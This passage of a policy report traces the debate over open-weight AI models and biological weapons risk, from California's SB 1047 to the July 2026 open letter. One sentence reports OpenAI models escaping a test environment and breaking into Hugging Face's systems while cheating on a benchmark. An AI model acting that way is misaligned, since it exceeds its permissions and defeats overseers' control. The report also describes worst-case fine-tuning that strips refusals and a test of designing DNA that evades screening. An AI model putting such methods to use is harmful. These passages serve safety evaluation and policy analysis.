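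Wiener made a mistake of his own about penalties. He told the investors that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. But Calvin's list of the August changes included limiting civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, so the July text was harsher than Wiener had said.

### Mozilla's objections

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August, also about the earlier text. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that publishes open models. Their letter did not discuss biological weapons. They complained that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty", and asked Wiener to define it properly with help from open-source developers, academics and businesses. They also wanted him to reconsider the testing rules for derivatives, give the regulator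 clear criteria for updating the thresholds, and broaden the bill's definition of open source.

Opponents of the bill compared a model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is sound in one respect, since neither developer can supervise a copy on someone else's computer. It is weaker as a comparison of what the products contribute, because a kidnapper already knows how to write a note, whereas the worry about biology was that a model would supply expertise the user lacked. The bill also concerned mass casualties and damage on a similar scale, not ordinary crime.

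The amendments met some of these requests. "Reasonable care" is also open to interpretation, but courts have long applied it. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training and instead had to record them before release. But the three organisations also wanted the law to divide responsibility among developers and users according to what each could do to prevent harm, and the company in the example above was still responsible for a stranger's $50,000 modification.

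Mozilla later called for a veto, though its president, Mark Surman, said, "We're not against there being AI regulation, just the opposite." He compared the bill to a rule against producing "raw materials that might be used to produce something dangerous", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Governments do restrict some raw materials, including ingredients for explosives, and the final bill blocked a release only when the risk was unreasonable.

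Mozilla accepted that developers had some responsibility for their models and asked for a fairer share of it. It also praised CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, and offered to keep working on the text. Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers should have no liability for their models, an objection that no amendment could have met. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), published in August by the trade association NetChoice, made much the same argument. It acknowledged that the amendments were in good faith, but objected that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse".

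### Controlling physical tools instead

Some of the most influential opposition came from California Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties or created weapons, and cited NTIA's decision in July not to restrict open weights (Lofgren, 2024). But NTIA had also asked for more evidence about dangerous capabilities, and the bill's testing requirements would have produced some.

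On 15 August, Lofgren and seven colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. According to Roll Call, they argued that lawmakers could not reasonably expect developers to control everything people do with a model, and that having to certify outcomes could undermine users' privacy. Mozilla and its co-signatories had made the same argument in similar words a week earlier. Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo cited Mozilla's 2023 statement in another letter on 19 August, about the amended bill.

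The most serious answer to the biological case for the bill came in the letter of 19 August. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the federal government should address the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by regulating the physical tools attackers need. California could not stop someone in another state from publishing a modified model, which Californians could then download. Lofgren and Eshoo concluded that SB 1047 would have "minimal effect" on anyone trying to build such a weapon.

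There is a good case for physical controls, because they work whether an attacker has used an American model, a foreign one or none. SB 1047 could have done little about weights that a company with no ties to California published abroad.

The point about state borders is less convincing. The bill's main check came before the original release, so it did not depend on catching modified copies later. Senator Scott Wiener maintained that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Andreessen Horowitz had noticed that the text did not specify this, and courts might have had to settle the matter. But most of the top AI laboratories were in California anyway, as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety pointed out in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Wiener's office.

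Physical controls also did not justify leaving models unregulated. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that robust controls already existed for many physical threats, but that Congress and federal agencies were still considering more. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice, another of the bill's sponsors, that it was surprising to see a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state. If physical controls sometimes fail, it helps if fewer people have the expertise to exploit those failures. To defeat the bill on these grounds, its opponents needed to show that its drawbacks outweighed this extra protection, which is harder than showing that physical controls are useful.

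The bill's supporters also had problems with their evidence. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, dated 11 August, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that national security experts "have shown" that models were rapidly becoming dangerously capable of building biological weapons. He relied largely on press interviews. An expert who had tested one model said such tools had become "quite good" within a year, and Kevin Esvelt, the biologist behind the 2023 hackathon, expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. These were informed opinions, but the RAND and OpenAI experiments had found no significant advantage from the models of 2023. Wiener quoted Esvelt about the danger and did not present him as a supporter of the bill.

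The bill's most famous supporters were computer scientists rather than biosecurity specialists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, endorsed it, and Bengio defended it in *Fortune*. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", but his statement for Wiener's press release was about the risks of powerful AI in general. Hendrycks and Calvin likewise emphasised testing and safeguards as models became more powerful.

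The largest companies had already promised the White House, and a summit in Seoul, that they would test for catastrophic risks. Wiener argued that the public should not have to rely on promises nobody could enforce. His argument did not require proof that existing models were dangerous. Under the bill, a company could publish its weights if the tests found no serious danger. It would still have to pay for audits and accept some legal risk, and the opponents were right that this might discourage some harmless releases.

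### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate gave its final approval on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it a month later.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power rather than its risks. He warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", a passage quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In his view, the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a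 large system.

Newsom's reasons for the veto did not include open weights or biology. His point about specialised models applies to biology, since biological design tools such as Evo were far too small for the bill to cover. But that is a reason to regulate more models, which the coalition against the bill would have opposed even more. His focus on where people deploy AI would have done little to stop an attacker using a downloaded model in private.

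Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day and repeated, in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government. In a statement released by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

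## New evidence and the July 2026 open letter

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the best experiments on AI and biological weapons had used models from 2023 and compared written plans. Within a year, researchers had put novices to work in a laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to make one of its open-weight models as dangerous as it could before releasing it.

### Anthropic's precaution and OpenAI's worst-case test

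In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against biological misuse, though it had not shown that the model could help a novice make a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company as saying it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT Agent that summer. The research group Epoch AI concludes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the companies' tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, because the tests left the danger plausible.

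Anthropic's new measures included filters on its service and better protection of the weights against theft, neither of which works once the weights are published. A developer with the same doubt about a model it planned to publish would have to withhold it, weaken it or accept the risk.

OpenAI had to make that decision about gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is little evidence of what an attacker could do after modifying it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified the model as an attacker might. They first rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, which did not noticeably reduce its other abilities. They then trained it to use a web browser for biology problems and to find errors that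 they had planted in laboratory protocols. They assumed that the attacker had skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have built such a model from scratch.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model scored one point above o3, one of the company's closed models, on one test and below it on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers agreed that the model had not reached High, and OpenAI published the weights.

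This was a much better test than counting refusals, and it supported the release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and all the tests were done on a computer. Wallace and colleagues also did not give rival open models the same training, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss outperformed those models. The result applies only to the attack methods of 2025, and people will be able to modify the published weights with later methods.

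### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, with no clear effect on its biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues tried reducing such data more thoroughly. Their team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and EleutherAI, the open-model group that had joined Mozilla in criticising SB 1047.

Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology from the training data. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology but as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps,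 but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That is a real improvement, but 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion the models were first trained on, and a well-organised attacker might collect more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, and no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together. The models were small, and the questions were only a proxy for the ability to make a weapon.

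In 2024, Johns Hopkins pointed to Evo, a DNA-design model, as evidence that outsiders can restore what a developer leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues do not refute this, but they show that a developer can make it considerably harder without limiting who may download the model.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether models help beginners with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

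Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants who could use AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

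Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the group without, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages the team monitored, more people reached the stage with models than without. In an analysis it had not planned in advance, the team pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A very large benefit therefore looks unlikely for these users and models, but a moderate one is still plausible.

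The trial supports the view CDT and others had put to NTIA that practical work is a serious obstacle. More than nine in ten people failed with or without a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the team had expected to depend on hands-on teaching. Some practical barriers may be lower than people on either side assumed.

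All the models were closed, but their developers had switched off the filters that block dangerous biology, so the result is a rough guide to open models of similar ability. It is not a worst case, because nobody had fine-tuned the models for the work and 40% of the people with access to them never uploaded an image for advice. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a more worrying conclusion from UK AISI's research, that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". The two findings are compatible, since a model can make individual steps easier long before most novices can complete the whole sequence.

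### Biology tests of the 2026 models

AI models have improved a good deal since that trial. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 on 322 questions about practical virology. It scored 52%, better than every human expert who had taken the test. Open models were not far behind in general ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated a Chinese open-weight model released in June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By mid-2026 anyone could download a model more capable overall than those in the laboratory trial.

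There is less public evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI did compare the models' abilities, and found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses.

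SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all of the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Because users can remove an open model's refusals, these results reveal little about the open models themselves, but they matter for the comparison with closed ones. The reasoning in Hugging Face's comment to NTIA implies that open weights add more risk as closed models' safeguards improve. The best safeguards now seem stronger than in 2024, so the marginal risk from an equally capable open model has probably grown, although SecureBio had not yet tested how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

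The official assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the dispute in July, covers only hacking, not biology (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, a small independent study, Agarwal (2026) reports that K3 correctly answered 88.9% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, did almost as well, at 85.0%, so the questions are too easy to show how much K3 could help someone in a laboratory.

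### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Before K3, American policy had moved towards openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release weights, but asked CAISI to test leading models for national security risks. That September Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help with biological weapons. The law covers open-weight developers but does not forbid them from releasing weights. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on transparency.

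The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026, called it a rival to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Policymakers in Washington were discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI, Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories that American officials accused of improper "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

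On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy lists the first 25 signatories, including Mozilla, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Mistral. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, and Microsoft's copy lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, most of them companies. The civil liberties and digital rights groups that had helped broaden support for Mozilla's 2023 statement, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, are not on the list.

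Most of the letter is about access, competition and customers' control over their own data. On safety, the signatories go further than Mozilla did in 2023 by acknowledging "real and distinct risks", namely that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights", because defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

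Open-source advocates have a case on cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so the company ran open models on its own machines. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate the advantage to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

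The signatories never mention biology, where the argument is much weaker. A programmer who uses an AI model to find a software flaw can fix it and send the correction to millions of computers. Someone who uses the same model to design a vaccine still has to test it, manufacture it and give it to people. The signatories could have argued that open models speed up vaccine work and outbreak detection, which may well be true, but they would also have had to explain why this outweighs the help to an attacker.

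The signatories also ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a sensible rule for fraud or faulty software, where governments can learn from early cases, but the first demonstrated biological harm might be a pandemic. The letter leaves unclear whether a laboratory trial or a government test would count as a demonstration. If either would, the signatories and the bio-risk advocates may disagree less than they appear to.

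### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to stop attacks, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

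Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and hoped China would cooperate because it too has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

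His main objection to the letter was that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable enough model might let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. It actually produced an authorised vaccine in under a year, though making and distributing enough doses took longer. Even so, an attacker who needs weeks would be well ahead of a defender who needs many months.

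The first half of the comparison is less certain. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had good equipment and eight weeks, and nearly all failed. Amodei was writing about future models, and said that testing should decide the matter. But testing a model before release can show only what the model helps people do, not how fast a country could make vaccines.

He also did not say what should happen when a model fails testing. As under SB 1047, the developer of a closed model might be able to add filters and release it anyway, so mandatory testing would in practice mainly stop open releases. That is different from banning all open weights, but the coalition has reason to ask where the threshold would be and who would set it.

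The coalition's public answers were again mostly about cybersecurity. On the day of Amodei's post, Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models for defence. The company acknowledged that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but said "those risks are not unique to open systems". Mozilla had said much the same in 2023, but developers of closed models can do more about misuse once they find it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more, another argument that works better for software than for biological viruses.

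Some developers of open models have accepted delays for testing. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, out of concern about hacking rather than biology, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, responded by warning about open-weight models with leading hacking skills, three weeks after his company signed the July letter.

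### Who stands to gain

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition. Action against distillation, which he does support, would also help Anthropic.

The letter's backers have as much at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build on them. Cheap open models also make it harder for closed developers to charge high prices. It is less clear how Mozilla, which has a non-profit parent, would gain from any particular model's release.

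Commercial interest does not perfectly predict a company's position on open weights. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, yet both signed the letter. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that they also publish smaller open-weight models while keeping their best ones closed. They could therefore endorse openness without promising to release anything dangerous.

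### Screening DNA orders

Some measures against biological attack do not depend on who controls a model. Anyone building a virus from its sequence usually needs to buy DNA, and suppliers can check both the order and the customer. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argues for stricter screening. He guesses that open models able to help amateurs significantly would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, though this figure is very uncertain. He puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and Covid-19's toll at 30 million. Multiplying these gives little more than 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of his estimate must come from a higher chance or from worse pandemics.

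Greenblatt nevertheless advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases, because he expects open models to help outside researchers reduce that larger danger. He prefers better screening of DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the biological risk at that level of ability. Screening would no longer be enough once models could help invent new weapons.

Screening also has to keep up with AI. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to design viral DNA fragments that pass a common type of screening and can later be joined together. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused in 23% of attempts, and it outperformed the median human expert on the group of tasks that includes this one. A supplier that only compares orders with a list of known pathogens may therefore miss some dangerous orders.

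The AI Action Plan recommended that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill on DNA-synthesis screening, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Screening fits the coalition's position, since CDT and Lofgren had argued for controlling physical materials rather than models. Yet the July letter's requests to policymakers cover computing power, shared training resources and avoiding "premature restrictions", and none concerns DNA.

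### US policy at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no federal law bars American companies from publishing a model's weights because of biological risk, or requires them to test the model's biological abilities first. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models, but The Next Web reported that it dealt with cyber risk and did not yet cover open models. CAISI can test an open model after its release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then anyone can download it. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, can write testing guidelines but cannot make them binding, as Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* points out. The state laws require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but let them decide whether to publish weights.
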